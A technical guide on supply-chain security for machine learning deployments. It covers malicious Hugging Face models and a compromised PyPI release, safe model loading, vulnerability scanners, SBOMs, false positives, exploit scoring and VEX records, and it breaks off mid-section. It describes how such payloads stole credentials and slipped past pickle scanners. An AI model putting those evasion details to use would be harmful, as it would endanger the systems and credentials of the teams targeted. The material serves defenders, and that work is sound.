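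The code collected the Kubernetes service account's token and environment variables, which often hold passwords and access tokens, and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Many machine learning clusters allow all traffic to Hugging Face, and a firewall with that rule would not have stopped this. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and made its database password and OpenAI key public.

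The account then changed its name and, about five hours after the first model, uploaded a second one. It contained no weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face reportedly showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. PyTorch's restricted loading would have blocked the pickle files in the first model, and the sandbox in which `transformers` runs chat templates would have blocked the template. The remote code would still have run for anyone who had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

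### Why a new malicious package has no CVE

When an attacker takes over a trusted package and publishes a harmful release, a vulnerability scanner finds no match in its advisory database because nobody has reported the release yet. Later advisories may also use other identifiers, such as PYSEC-2026-2 for a compromised release of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware in that release ran on installation and stole credentials.

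Teams use the package elementary-data to monitor the quality of their data. On 24 April 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated build process and published a malicious version, 0.23.3. Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, found that the only changes from the previous version were the new version number and one added file. Python runs code in files of that type every time it starts, even if no program uses the package. The malware collected secrets including cloud credentials, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens.

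| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April, 22:20 | The attacker publishes version 0.23.3 on PyPI |
| 24 April, 22:24 | A matching container image appears in GitHub's registry |
| 24 April, 22:54 | Time stamp of an automated detection by OpenSSF's Package Analysis project |
| 25 April, 06:18 | A user reports the malicious code to the maintainers |
| 25 April, 09:45 | The maintainers remove the release |
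| 27 April, 01:40 | The first record enters OpenSSF's collection of malicious packages |

heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft* gives the time of the image, and OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026), the package's entry in an open advisory database, gives most of the other times. The entry lists 24 April as its publication date, but it was first imported into the collection about 40 hours after the release had disappeared from PyPI. A scanner that relied on this collection would have missed the package while it was online. An auditor who looked only at the publication date would wrongly conclude that a scan on 25 April should have caught it.

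A later scan can still find the package in an image built that night if the scanner also loads entries whose identifiers begin with MAL. By then the malware may already have sent out the credentials. The maintainers said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Compromised open source package pushed malicious Elementary CLI release to developers* that the release was online for roughly 12 hours. They told users to replace it with version 0.23.4, delete cached files and assume that "any credentials accessible to the environment where it ran" were exposed. They also warned that automated build machines are at particular risk because these machines usually hold many secrets.

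The container image carried the tags `0.23.3` and `latest`, so a team could pin the Python package to a safe version and still download the malware by pulling the `latest` image. Trend Micro found that the project's genuine build process had signed the malicious package, so a signature check would not have helped either.

### Getting a model in safely

1. The retailer should find the repository through the developer's own website and read the whole file list. It should not run any script that the description recommends without reading it first.
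2. It should choose safetensors weights and record the repository's full commit hash, which identifies one exact version. Scanning one version and loading another is pointless.
3. A separate machine or short-lived job should download the files, and a static scanner should check all of them. A scan that fails or skips a file counts as an alarm.
4. The first load should take place in an environment with no credentials, no access to shared storage and no network connection. A virtual machine isolates the model better than a container, which shares the host's operating system kernel. On Kubernetes, the team should also stop the cluster from placing a service account token in the pod.
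5. If the model does something unexpected, such as trying to open a connection, the team should discard the environment and investigate before loading the model anywhere else.

The loading code can enforce some of these choices:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/base-8b",
    revision="FULL_COMMIT_HASH",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
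)
```

With these settings, loading fails if the repository has no safetensors file or the model needs its own Python code. The code that loads the tokenizer must use the same revision and also refuse remote code. If the retailer has to use a model that needs custom code, an engineer should read the code, copy the approved version into the retailer's own repository and review every later change.

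### How long to wait before installing a release

Python packages need exact versions too, including the packages they depend on. A lock file can record each version with its hash, and the installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. This protects the retailer until somebody updates the lock file, when a malicious new release can get in.

Waiting a week before adopting a release would have avoided elementary-data 0.23.3 with more than six days to spare. Sharma's employer, StepSecurity, sells a check that holds back code changes adopting very new releases, and he writes that it would have flagged this one. Free tools such as the Python installer `uv` can do something similar. `uv` can ignore releases uploaded after a chosen date. The same wait makes sense for new versions of models, since the reverse-shell model took three days to be discovered.

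Waiting before using a new release works only if someone else examines it in the meantime. If every company waited a week, fewer users would discover malware early, although automated analysis would continue. Some malicious code also stays online for much longer than a week. Gu and colleagues found 27 hosted AI applications with backdoors, a few of which had been online for more than a year.

The delay is most harmful when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the image library that the retailer's server uses to read customers' photographs. Waiting a week to install the fix would leave the server open to attack by anyone who can send it a photograph. That danger is more immediate than the small chance that the release is malicious. If the flaw is in a function the server never uses, the retailer can wait.

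A reasonable rule is to wait seven days before installing a new release, with an exception when a published advisory describes a serious flaw that affects the retailer. The engineer should confirm the advisory somewhere other than the release notes, because an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix. They should then compare the package's files with those of the previous version. For elementary-data, that comparison would have shown a new file containing a single line of about 245 kilobytes of encoded text. The team can then install the release in an environment without credentials, run its tests there and move it to production the same day. If the comparison takes longer than expected, the retailer can switch off photo uploads until it is done.

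## Scanning container images for known vulnerabilities

The seven-day rule has an exception for serious published flaws, so the retailer needs to know which of those flaws affect its image. A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in an image and looks each one up in an advisory database. It doesn't run the software or search the code for new flaws. It can therefore report a flaw only if the affected package is on its list and a published advisory matches that package.

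### From layers to a list of packages

The scanner downloads and unpacks the image's layers. It then reads the package records in the layers and combines them into one list. If a later layer deleted a package, most scanners leave it off the list, because a running container can't use it.

On Debian and Ubuntu, the package manager keeps a text file with the name and version of everything it installed. Python's installer leaves a metadata folder for each package. Scanners mostly rely on these records and rarely examine the programs themselves, so they can miss software that was added to the image another way.

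| In the retailer's image | Record of it | Does the scanner list it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, installed with `apt` | Debian's package database | Yes |
| The library that reads customers' photographs, installed with `pip` | Python metadata folder | Yes |
| A JPEG decoder inside that library | Usually none | Usually not |
| A command-line tool copied in by hand | None, or build details inside the file | Sometimes |
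| The model weights | None | No |

Many Python packages include their own copies of libraries written in C, such as a JPEG decoder. If someone finds a serious flaw in the decoder, Debian may publish an advisory for its own decoder package, but that advisory doesn't match the copy inside the Python package. The scanner will report the flaw only if somebody also publishes an advisory for the Python package. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a similar gap in Java software, where scanners missed vulnerable code that developers had copied or repackaged.

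Engineers can also hide packages from scanners by accident if they shrink an image by deleting unused files, including the package records. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, because Trivy and Grype depended on records that could be deleted when the researchers removed unneeded files. They therefore wrote their own check, which took the vulnerabilities found in the original image and looked for the affected files in the smaller one.

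### Saving the list as an SBOM

A scanner can save its list of packages as an SBOM, usually in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. This is a CycloneDX entry for one package:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "jinja2",
  "version": "3.1.4",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/jinja2@3.1.4"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, which gives the package's source, name and version in one string. With an SBOM, the retailer can check its image against new advisories every day without unpacking 16 gigabytes of weights each time.

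However, scanning an SBOM can give a different result from scanning the image. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, compared the two on 48 images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry. They used the Jaccard similarity, the same score that identifies near-duplicate records, but with findings in place of runs of words:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one scanner reports 400 findings, another reports 300, and 200 appear on both lists. The two lists contain 500 distinct findings (400 + 300 − 200), so their similarity is 200/500 = 0.40. Similarity ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

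Trivy's findings from an image and from its own SBOM of that image had a similarity of only 0.55, compared with 0.59 for Grype and 0.87 for DepScan. The similarity between Trivy's and Grype's findings was 0.69 when they scanned the images directly, but about 0.10 when they read the same SBOM, whichever of the two had made it.

Churakova and colleagues conclude that SBOM quality does not explain why scanners' findings differ, since they differ even when the scanners are given the same SBOM. But the drop from 0.69 to 0.10 suggests that important information, such as which distribution release a package came from, is lost between writing an SBOM and reading it. They also cite a study of Python software in which inaccurate SBOMs could cause a scanner to miss 80% of vulnerabilities. The retailer should scan the image itself after each build. It can use the SBOM for daily checks if both methods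 give nearly the same findings on its own image.

### Matching names and versions

An advisory usually lists a package and a range of affected versions. For example, CVE-2024-56326 affects versions of Jinja before 3.1.5. The flaw lets a template escape Jinja's sandbox, which the retailer relies on when it runs a downloaded model's chat template. If a scanner finds Jinja 3.1.4 in the image, it compares that version with the affected range and reports the flaw.

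A scanner can fail to match a package to a known vulnerability because the two are listed under different names. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, describes affected software with Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which identify a vendor and a product, while package managers use their own names. Mandl and colleagues explain that translating between the two naming schemes is often ambiguous, so a scanner can miss a package or match the wrong one.

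Matching on version numbers can also give wrong results. Scanners differ in whether they count a test release such as 1.4.0-alpha.1 as part of an affected range. Linux distributions add security fixes to the older versions they already supply, so Debian's package of Jinja 3.1.2 can be safe even though the general advisory covers everything before 3.1.5. For such packages, the scanner needs the distribution's own advisories.

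The lookup can't find a flaw until an advisory for it is published, so the retailer has to repeat the lookup while the image is in use.

Finally, the scanner attaches a severity, often based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and rates 9 or more as critical. The scanner generally copies the score or rating from a database instead of working it out for the specific image. Different databases can list different severities for the same vulnerability, and the score doesn't show whether the retailer's server ever uses the faulty function.

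### The main advisory databases in 2026

Most of these databases refer to flaws by CVE identifiers, which the CVE Program assigns. The US non-profit MITRE runs the program, largely with federal money. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), the program nearly collapsed in 2025 when its contract was about to expire, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA intervened at the last minute. In April 2026 the program's future was again uncertain.

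The NVD adds details to each CVE entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, in a process NIST calls enrichment. NIST fell behind after its contract for this work lapsed in February 2024. An inspector general's report, summarised in Smith's *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (2026), found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but 48,171 new CVEs appeared that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

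On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. NIST (2026) gives the growth in submissions as the reason: they rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to three groups:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in software that a US executive order defines as critical, including operating systems, web browsers and container environments.

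The NVD still lists all other CVEs but marks them "Not Scheduled". NIST also no longer routinely enriches the backlog of entries from before March 2026, or routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that the inspector general found nearly 80% of submissions already had a score, so the loss of NIST's scores may matter less than it seems. In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

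For the retailer, missing lists of affected products are a bigger problem than missing scores. A scanner that relies on the NVD's lists can't match a flaw to a package if the NVD has no list for that flaw. A specialist library for serving language models may well fall outside NIST's priority groups, so its flaws could stay unmatched for a long time.

Other databases can fill much of this gap because they describe flaws by package name and version. Mandl and colleagues report that, around the start of 2026, GitHub's Advisory Database had roughly 25,000 to 30,000 entries and OSV, an open database that began at Google and combines many sources, had about 100,000. These sizes are rough, since the same researchers count 210,000 advisories for JavaScript packages alone, more than their total for OSV, which also covers JavaScript. The retailer needs a scanner that uses both a package-level database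 for Python and the advisories of the distribution in its base image.

### What is different about machine learning images

Machine learning images are large, and the application may never use most of their contents. Zhang and colleagues examined 15 containers for training, fine-tuning or running models, built from eight TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA images released between 2020 and 2022. They ran each container's task, recorded which files it opened and deleted the rest. This reduced the containers' size by 36% to 80%, and by more than half in 13 of the 15 cases. A PyTorch container for fine-tuning a language model shrank from 8.52 to 1.74 gigabytes.

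The unused files accounted for 66% to 99% of the CVEs that Grype reported. Removing them cut the count in the PyTorch container from 390 to 20, but it eliminated a much smaller share of critical vulnerabilities. The researchers' results for all 15 containers add up to 250 critical findings, of which 197 remained. The 99% figure comes from two TensorFlow containers that had no critical findings even before the removal.

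Raw counts can be especially misleading in these images. In one of those two TensorFlow containers, 462 of the 887 CVEs came from `linux-libc-dev`, a package of header files for compiling programs against the Linux kernel. Its advisories concern the kernel, but a container uses the host machine's kernel. Deleting the package from a serving image is sensible because nobody compiles anything there, but this doesn't fix flaws in the host's kernel.

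The machine learning packages made up 53% to 97% of the containers' size but accounted for few of the reported CVEs. The counts also varied greatly between packages, with Grype reporting 218 CVEs for one version of TensorFlow and only one for PyTorch 1.12.1. Zhang and colleagues ask whether machine learning packages are more secure or have simply received less scrutiny. The retailer can't tell which from a scan, so it shouldn't treat a short list of PyTorch findings as evidence that PyTorch is safe. Some of the GPU libraries are also closed source, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for flaws.

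These images are several years old, so their CVE counts are weak evidence about current releases. But the causes of the unneeded content still apply. A base image built for many uses contains training functions that a server never calls, and installing one package also installs all its dependencies.

The retailer can keep separate images for training and serving, and leave compilers and header files out of the serving image. Tools that automatically remove unused files need more care. If nobody uploads a photo during the test run, the tool may delete the photo-processing library, and the assistant will fail when a customer sends one. The team should also save a package list before removing anything, so that a later scan doesn't look clean just because the package records are missing.

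### A scan of 52,895 Docker Hub images

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) is the largest comparison of scanners covered here. The researchers listed 12.7 million repositories and ranked images by how often people had downloaded them or other images built on them. They scanned the top 52,895, usually the version tagged `latest`. These repositories account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads.

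Each image went through six scanners. Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner looked for vulnerabilities, Syft listed the components, and two others checked for secrets and unsafe settings. At least one vulnerability scanner reported a known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images and a critical one in 93.4%. The median image had 885 findings, but a flaw reported by several scanners counts up to three times.

Syft found components in 96.3% of the images, the same share in which the scanners found vulnerabilities. Many of the remaining 3.7% may appear clean only because the scanners couldn't identify any packages in them.

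An image's download count had almost no correlation with its number of distinct vulnerabilities (−0.01). The time since its last update made a larger difference. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for those last updated earlier. Docker's official images had a median of 455, compared with 886 for the rest.

A flaw in a base image can spread to many other images. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, was present in 23,013 of the scanned images whose layers the researchers had traced. Another 1.13 million images had inherited an affected layer. If the retailer's base image has that flaw, the usual fix is to rebuild on an updated base. Updating the retailer's own Python packages won't replace the base image's copy of zlib.

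The sample contains the most widely used images, so the percentages don't describe Docker Hub as a whole or machine learning images in particular.

The three vulnerability scanners gave very different results:

| Scanner | Scans completed | Findings | Share rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grype | 96.4% | 59.1 million | 3.7% |
| Trivy | 79.9% | 45.0 million | 3.3% |
| OSV-Scanner | 94.6% | 38.0 million | 9.8% |

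OSV-Scanner reported the fewest findings overall but the largest number of critical ones. If the retailer blocked every image with a critical finding, the scanner it chose could determine which images passed.

Kapelinski and colleagues then counted each combination of image, vulnerability and package once, which left 80.7 million distinct findings. Only 2.7% of these appeared in the results of all three scanners, while 66.8% came from just one. The scanner with the most findings reported 66.9% of the total. The researchers conclude that the number of vulnerabilities reported depends largely on the scanner, and that relying on one scanner misses about one vulnerability in three.

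### How much of the disagreement is real

Failed scans account for part of the disagreement. Trivy failed on about one image in five, so those images could not count as agreement. Four in five of its error messages reported a timeout while waiting for access to its cache, because several copies were running at once. If the failures were unrelated to the images' contents, excluding every image on which any of the three scanners failed would raise the 2.7% only to about 4%.

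A larger part of the disagreement may come from different names for the same flaw. Churakova and colleagues give the example of the Jinja vulnerability, which is CVE-2024-56326 in the NVD and GHSA-q2x7-8rv6-6q7h in GitHub's database. The security company Snyk uses a third identifier. Kapelinski and colleagues do not describe merging such identifiers. If they left them separate, one flaw reported under two names would count as two disagreements. The same can happen with package names, for example if one scanner reports `openssl` and another `libssl3`.

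The totals suggest that this matters most for OSV-Scanner. At least two scanners reported 26.8 million of the distinct findings, and Grype and Trivy shared 22.2 million. OSV-Scanner can therefore have shared at most about 7 million of its 38.0 million findings with either of them. In Churakova's study, only 52% of OSV-Scanner's findings had CVE identifiers, compared with at least 93% for each of the other tools. Many of the findings unique to OSV-Scanner were probably flaws that the others had reported under another name.

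Grype and Trivy agreed more closely in the smaller study. Their similarity was 0.694, the highest of any pair among seven tools, and it rose to 0.76 when Churakova and colleagues counted only findings with CVE identifiers. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.76 share about 86% of their findings. For findings with GitHub identifiers alone, the similarity was 0.04, perhaps because Trivy reports the CVE identifier when a flaw has both.

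In the Docker Hub study, the similarity between Grype and Trivy can't have been higher than about 0.41. Even if Trivy had completed every scan, the similarity probably wouldn't have exceeded about 0.5. The rest of the gap between the two studies could come from different images, scanner versions or ways of matching package names.

Churakova and colleagues suspected that the choice of database was a major cause of disagreement between tools. Across pairs of tools, they found a correlation of 0.88 between the number of databases two tools shared and the similarity of their findings. They compared the databases only by name and studied only seven tools, so the correlation supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

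The 66.9% figure also needs careful interpretation because it is a share of everything that any scanner reported, and nobody checked whether those findings were correct. If Grype raised a million false alarms that the others didn't, its share would rise and theirs would fall. The advice to use more than one scanner may still be right, but this study can't show how many real vulnerabilities the second one adds.

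### A test with known answers

Measuring recall requires a list of correct answers. Mandl and colleagues built one from OSV in March 2026, with 1,000 entries that each link a vulnerability to an exact package version. A quarter of the entries concern Python packages from PyPI, and the rest cover Java, JavaScript and .NET. The researchers gave the same packages and versions to two advisory services and three scanning tools, which did not include Grype.

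| Tool or service | PyPI vulnerabilities found | Share of its PyPI findings that were on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 95% | 67% |
| Trivy | 94% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 86% | 40% |
| OSS Index | 78% | 53% |
| Dependency-Track | 69% | 66% |

Trivy found 96% of the entries across all four languages. This result is compatible with the Docker Hub study because the test conditions differed. Mandl and colleagues supplied the correct package names and versions, so the tools didn't have to unpack an image or search for its packages. They also converted the results to a common set of identifiers. The test left out operating system packages, which accounted for 76.9% of the high and critical findings on Docker Hub.

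The results suggest that Trivy is good at matching Python packages to known vulnerabilities when it has an accurate list of the packages. Its misses in the retailer's image are therefore more likely to come from software missing from the list, such as the JPEG decoder. The percentages in the last column do not measure precision, because a finding that is absent from OSV can still be correct.

The comparison may favour Trivy. The researchers say that only Dependency-Track could have used OSV data directly, and that they switched this source off, but their overview of the tools lists OSV among Trivy's main sources. When they later rebuilt the list, small changes in the data changed the scores of several tools. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

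### Choosing scanners

The retailer should begin with a scanner that covers its base image's distribution and its Python packages, then test it on an image with known contents. The test image should contain an old `apt` package, an old Python package, a program copied in by hand and a Python package that bundles a vulnerable C library. The scanner may detect only the two old packages, which have records. The team then needs another way to track the rest, such as a hand-written SBOM entry for each program an engineer copies in.

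A second scanner is most useful if it covers something the first one doesn't. Churakova and colleagues recommend combining tools whose results have low similarity, but low similarity can also mean that one tool finds very little. Vexy's results had almost no overlap with those of the other tools, and it reported only 191 vulnerabilities across 48 images, while Trivy reported 12,288. A better way to choose is to compare the scanners' databases and the package types they can read, then check a sample of the findings that only one of them reports.

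Before comparing two reports, the team should convert the identifiers to a common form, or someone may investigate the same Jinja flaw twice. OSV's records link many GitHub identifiers to CVEs.

The extra computing time is usually small. In the Docker Hub study, running all six scanners took a median of 117 seconds per image, although the slowest case took more than two and a half hours. The retailer's image is unusually large, so the team should measure the scan time before setting a limit. Reviewing the additional findings will take much more work than producing them, especially if many are false alarms. The team could run the main scanner on every build and the second one before each release.

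### Noticing a failed scan

A failed scan can look like a clean one. If a script counts the vulnerabilities in a report and Trivy stops before writing anything, the script may record zero. The script below treats an error or an unusually short package list as a failure:

```sh
trivy image --scanners vuln --list-all-pkgs \
  --cache-dir "/tmp/trivy-$JOB_ID" --timeout 30m \
  --format json --output scan.json \
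  "registry.example/support-assistant@$DIGEST" || exit 1

packages=$(jq '[.Results[]?.Packages[]?] | length' scan.json)
[ "$packages" -ge 300 ] || exit 1
```

Each job has its own cache, which prevents the conflict that caused most of Trivy's errors on Docker Hub, but every job has to download the advisory database again. The longer timeout gives Trivy time to read a large image.

The number 300 is only an example. The team should set the minimum slightly below the package count of the last good build. The median Docker Hub image had 205 components, so a machine learning image with only 12 probably has missing package records or an unsupported format. If the scanner reads all the Python packages but none from Debian, the total may still exceed the minimum, so it is safer to set a separate minimum for each package type.

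Teams often set `--exit-code 1` so that Trivy stops the build when it finds a vulnerability. Trivy also exits with code 1 when the scan itself fails, so the exit code doesn't show which happened. Using a different number for findings solves the problem.

The job should also record the scanner's version and the date of its advisory database. If the database download fails and the scanner uses last month's copy, it will miss every advisory published since. The team should pin the scanner's version too, because attackers have compromised Trivy itself.

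A scan of an old base image can miss vulnerabilities even when the scanner works properly. Once a distribution stops supporting a release, it may stop publishing advisories for it, which leaves the scanner with nothing new to match. This is a particular risk for machine learning images that stay on an old base because a GPU library requires it. The team should check when support for the base image ends and treat an unsupported release as a problem regardless of the scan results.

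Comparing each report with the previous one can reveal failures that the other checks miss. If the retailer's image had 400 findings yesterday and has 12 today, an engineer should find out which packages changed. A new base image could explain the drop, but so could a missing package database.

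## Deciding which image findings need action

A scan of the retailer's image may produce several hundred findings. Most won't need urgent work, but the few that do are easy to miss. The team needs a way to sort the findings and a record of which ones it set aside and why.

### Three kinds of false positive

People call a finding a false positive for three different reasons, and each calls for a different check:

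- The package is absent. A later layer may have deleted it, for instance. Microsoft's scanner reads the package records in every layer, and Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues (2025), in *SBOMproof*, found that it listed up to 10% more packages than the images contained. An engineer can settle the question by looking in the finished image.
- The version is not affected. Debian may have added the fix to an older version, for example. The distribution's own advisory settles this.
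- The flawed code is never reached. The package and version match the advisory, but the service doesn't call the faulty function. Establishing this requires knowledge of the application, and the next code change can alter the answer.

### Nine confirmed findings out of 113

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, scanned open-source projects with Grype and Trivy and checked 113 of the findings by hand. They searched the project for uses of the flawed functions if an advisory named them, and otherwise read the source code. They confirmed nine findings and counted the other 104, or 92%, as false positives, mainly because the project never used the flawed code.

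The same scanners did very well when Bufalino and colleagues used a different definition, counting a finding as correct if Debian's security tracker listed the installed version as affected. On 20 popular Debian-based images, excluding kernel packages, Grype and Trivy each found all 261 known flaws and raised two false alarms, a precision of 99%. The two studies also scanned different kinds of packages, but an auditor who sees either percentage should first check what the study counted as a false alarm.

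The 113 findings come from 16 projects, four each in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, although one sentence in the paper mentions four repositories. Seven of the nine confirmed findings were in just two projects, a music organiser and a small web framework. Without those two, the confirmed share falls from 8% to about 2%. If the findings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8% share would be about 4% to 14%. The true uncertainty is larger because findings in the same project tend to be right or wrong together.

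Zhou and colleagues scanned lists of language packages instead of images, so the sample contains no Debian packages. They also did not examine dynamically loaded code or libraries bundled inside other packages, both common in machine learning software. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) found 39 Python packages that bundled a native library with a vulnerable function that Python code could reach. The retailer can expect many of its Python findings to need no urgent action, but it can't assume that 92% of them are harmless.

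### Kernel headers and repeated findings

Kernel headers, which don't contain the kernel's flawed code, also cause irrelevant findings outside machine learning images. When Bufalino and colleagues removed eight kernel packages from the package lists of the 20 Debian-based images, Trivy's findings fell from 4,547 to 1,243. Grype's count did not change, so the team should check how its own scanner treats these packages.

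Whoever runs the cluster still has to patch the host's kernel, because an attacker inside a container could use a kernel flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

Trivy's remaining 1,243 findings covered only 263 distinct CVEs. Debian often builds several packages from the same source, and Trivy reports a flaw in that source once for each package. Grouping findings by CVE and source package gives a better estimate of the work involved.

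### Suspected secrets and unsafe defaults

TruffleHog flagged a possible secret in 76.9% of the Docker Hub images that Kapelinski and colleagues scanned. They checked a random sample of 1,100 hits by hand, and 1,097 were not credentials. About 60% of the hits were package checksums and operating system data, and many others were test files or documentation examples. The three plausible credentials were an application's service account key, an SSH host key and an access token in a log file.

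Even so, 0.3% of 4.9 million hits would be about 13,000 plausible credentials, with a range of roughly 5,000 to 39,000 because the estimate depends on only three examples. Kapelinski and colleagues advise teams to validate hits before acting on them and not to block a deployment on raw results. The median image had 13 hits, which an engineer can check by hand:

1. Find the file and the layer that added it. A long string in Debian's package records is probably a checksum. A private key in a library's test folder is probably public already, and comparing the file with the official package can confirm that.
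2. If the origin is unclear, find out who issued the credential. For one of the retailer's own, a harmless request, such as asking for the account's name, can show whether it works. A failed request is weaker evidence, because the service may accept the credential only from another network.
3. If the credential works, or nobody can tell, revoke and replace it. Then check the access logs for use by anyone else.

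If one build step adds a file containing a secret and a later step deletes it, the secret remains in the earlier layer, where a scanner that examines only the final file system will miss it. The secret scan should cover every layer, as well as the image's configuration and build history, which can contain passwords that engineers passed in as settings.

After revoking the credential, the team should rebuild the image without it. Docker can make a secret available during one build step without saving it in a layer:

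```dockerfile
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=index_token \
    ./install-packages.sh /run/secrets/index_token
```

This works only if the script doesn't copy the token into another file.

The study also checked image settings and found that 79.1% of the images had no dedicated user, so their programs run as root unless the deployment specifies another user. Adding a `USER` instruction is an easy fix, but the team has to check that the new user can read the model file. The checks also flagged a credential in an environment variable or file in 19.5% of images, but the researchers didn't verify those findings by hand. Docker's health check instruction was missing from 94.1% of images, which matters little to the retailer because Kubernetes uses its own health checks.

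### Severity and the likelihood of attack

A CVSS score rates how severe a flaw is, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared the two as ways to choose which flaws to examine. Using each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication, they selected the top 5% by each method and counted how many entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) in the following 180 days.

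| Flaws published | Later added to KEV | Selected by CVSS | Selected by EPSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because so many flaws had the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the top 5%, and the researchers ordered them by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have found only nine of the 40. In early 2026, the numbers were so small that breaking ties differently could have put either method ahead.

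EPSS therefore looks more useful for choosing what to examine first, but a low score is no guarantee of safety. Both methods together missed more than half of the flaws that later entered KEV. A small monthly probability also adds up. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the estimate to a year by assuming that the monthly probability p stays constant:

probability within a year = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

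For a score of 0.02, that gives about 22%. Real scores change, sometimes quickly. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days, so the team should check the scores again with each daily scan. EPSS estimates exploitation anywhere in the world and does not account for how the retailer has set up its server. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4. Version 5 followed in June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims a 23% improvement, but the company helped create EPSS.

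Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is a stronger reason to act than either score. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), according to vendors' reports, attackers had exploited 74.3% of the flaws selected from KEV, compared with 0.5% of those selected using CVSS alone. The paper acknowledges that those reports may favour the kinds of flaws that KEV lists.

KEV can also be late. CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to the list 82 days after the flaw's publication, and an entry's date doesn't show when the attacks began. The security company VulnCheck maintains a larger list, with 4,599 flaws according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The retailer can examine any finding on either list immediately, whatever its severity, but attackers may also be exploiting flaws that are on neither list.

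### Checking whether the service uses the flawed code

Reachability analysis tests whether a program can call a flawed function. A tool builds a call graph, which maps the functions that call one another, and searches it for a path from the program's starting point to the flawed function. When Zhou and colleagues applied function call analysis to their 113 findings, 42 remained, including all nine they had confirmed. In 12 Go programs, checking for the flawed functions cut 121 findings to 31. Go's vulnerability database names those functions in a form tools can read, but many advisories for other languages don't.

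Python is harder to analyse because programs often pass functions and classes as values, so the code doesn't show directly what it will call. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, built call graphs for two Python programs and then ran the programs. In one, 113 of the 123 functions marked unreachable ran, and in the other, 19 of 24 did. Four calls missing from the graph accounted for 50 of the 113 errors, because each one cut off every function further down the path. All five security findings that the tool had marked unreachable were in code that ran.

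The researchers chose programs for which the automatic call graph disagreed with one made by hand, so these error rates are probably higher than usual. The same problem could still affect the retailer's server, for example if it chooses a model class from a configuration file. If the analysis finds no path to a flaw, the team should treat the result as unknown.

Even when a program has a code path to a flaw, an attacker may not be able to exploit it. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of MongoDB, a database program that includes vulnerable code from the Brotli compression library. The code is reachable, but the default configuration never selects it.

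### Recording the decision with VEX

VEX gives the team a standard way to record its conclusion. A statement identifies a product, a vulnerability and a status: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The retailer might write this one for a kernel flaw reported against header files:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-NNNNN" },
  "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:oci/support-assistant@sha256%3ADIGEST" }],
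  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_present"
}
```

Trivy and Grype can read VEX files and hide the findings those files cover. But Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating a judgement, and somebody still has to do the analysis. Software can also generate VEX reports by looking up packages in a database. Churakova and colleagues tested seven tools and found that no group of five had more than 3.4% of their combined findings in common.

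Each VEX statement should have an author, a reason and a review date, and it should apply to one image digest. The team also needs to read a supplier's reasons before accepting its VEX file. If a supplier says a flaw is harmless because a feature is off by default, that reason doesn't apply to a retailer that has switched the feature on.

### From 500 findings to 12

Suppose the retailer's scan leaves 500 findings after the team has merged duplicates. The team reduces them in three steps:

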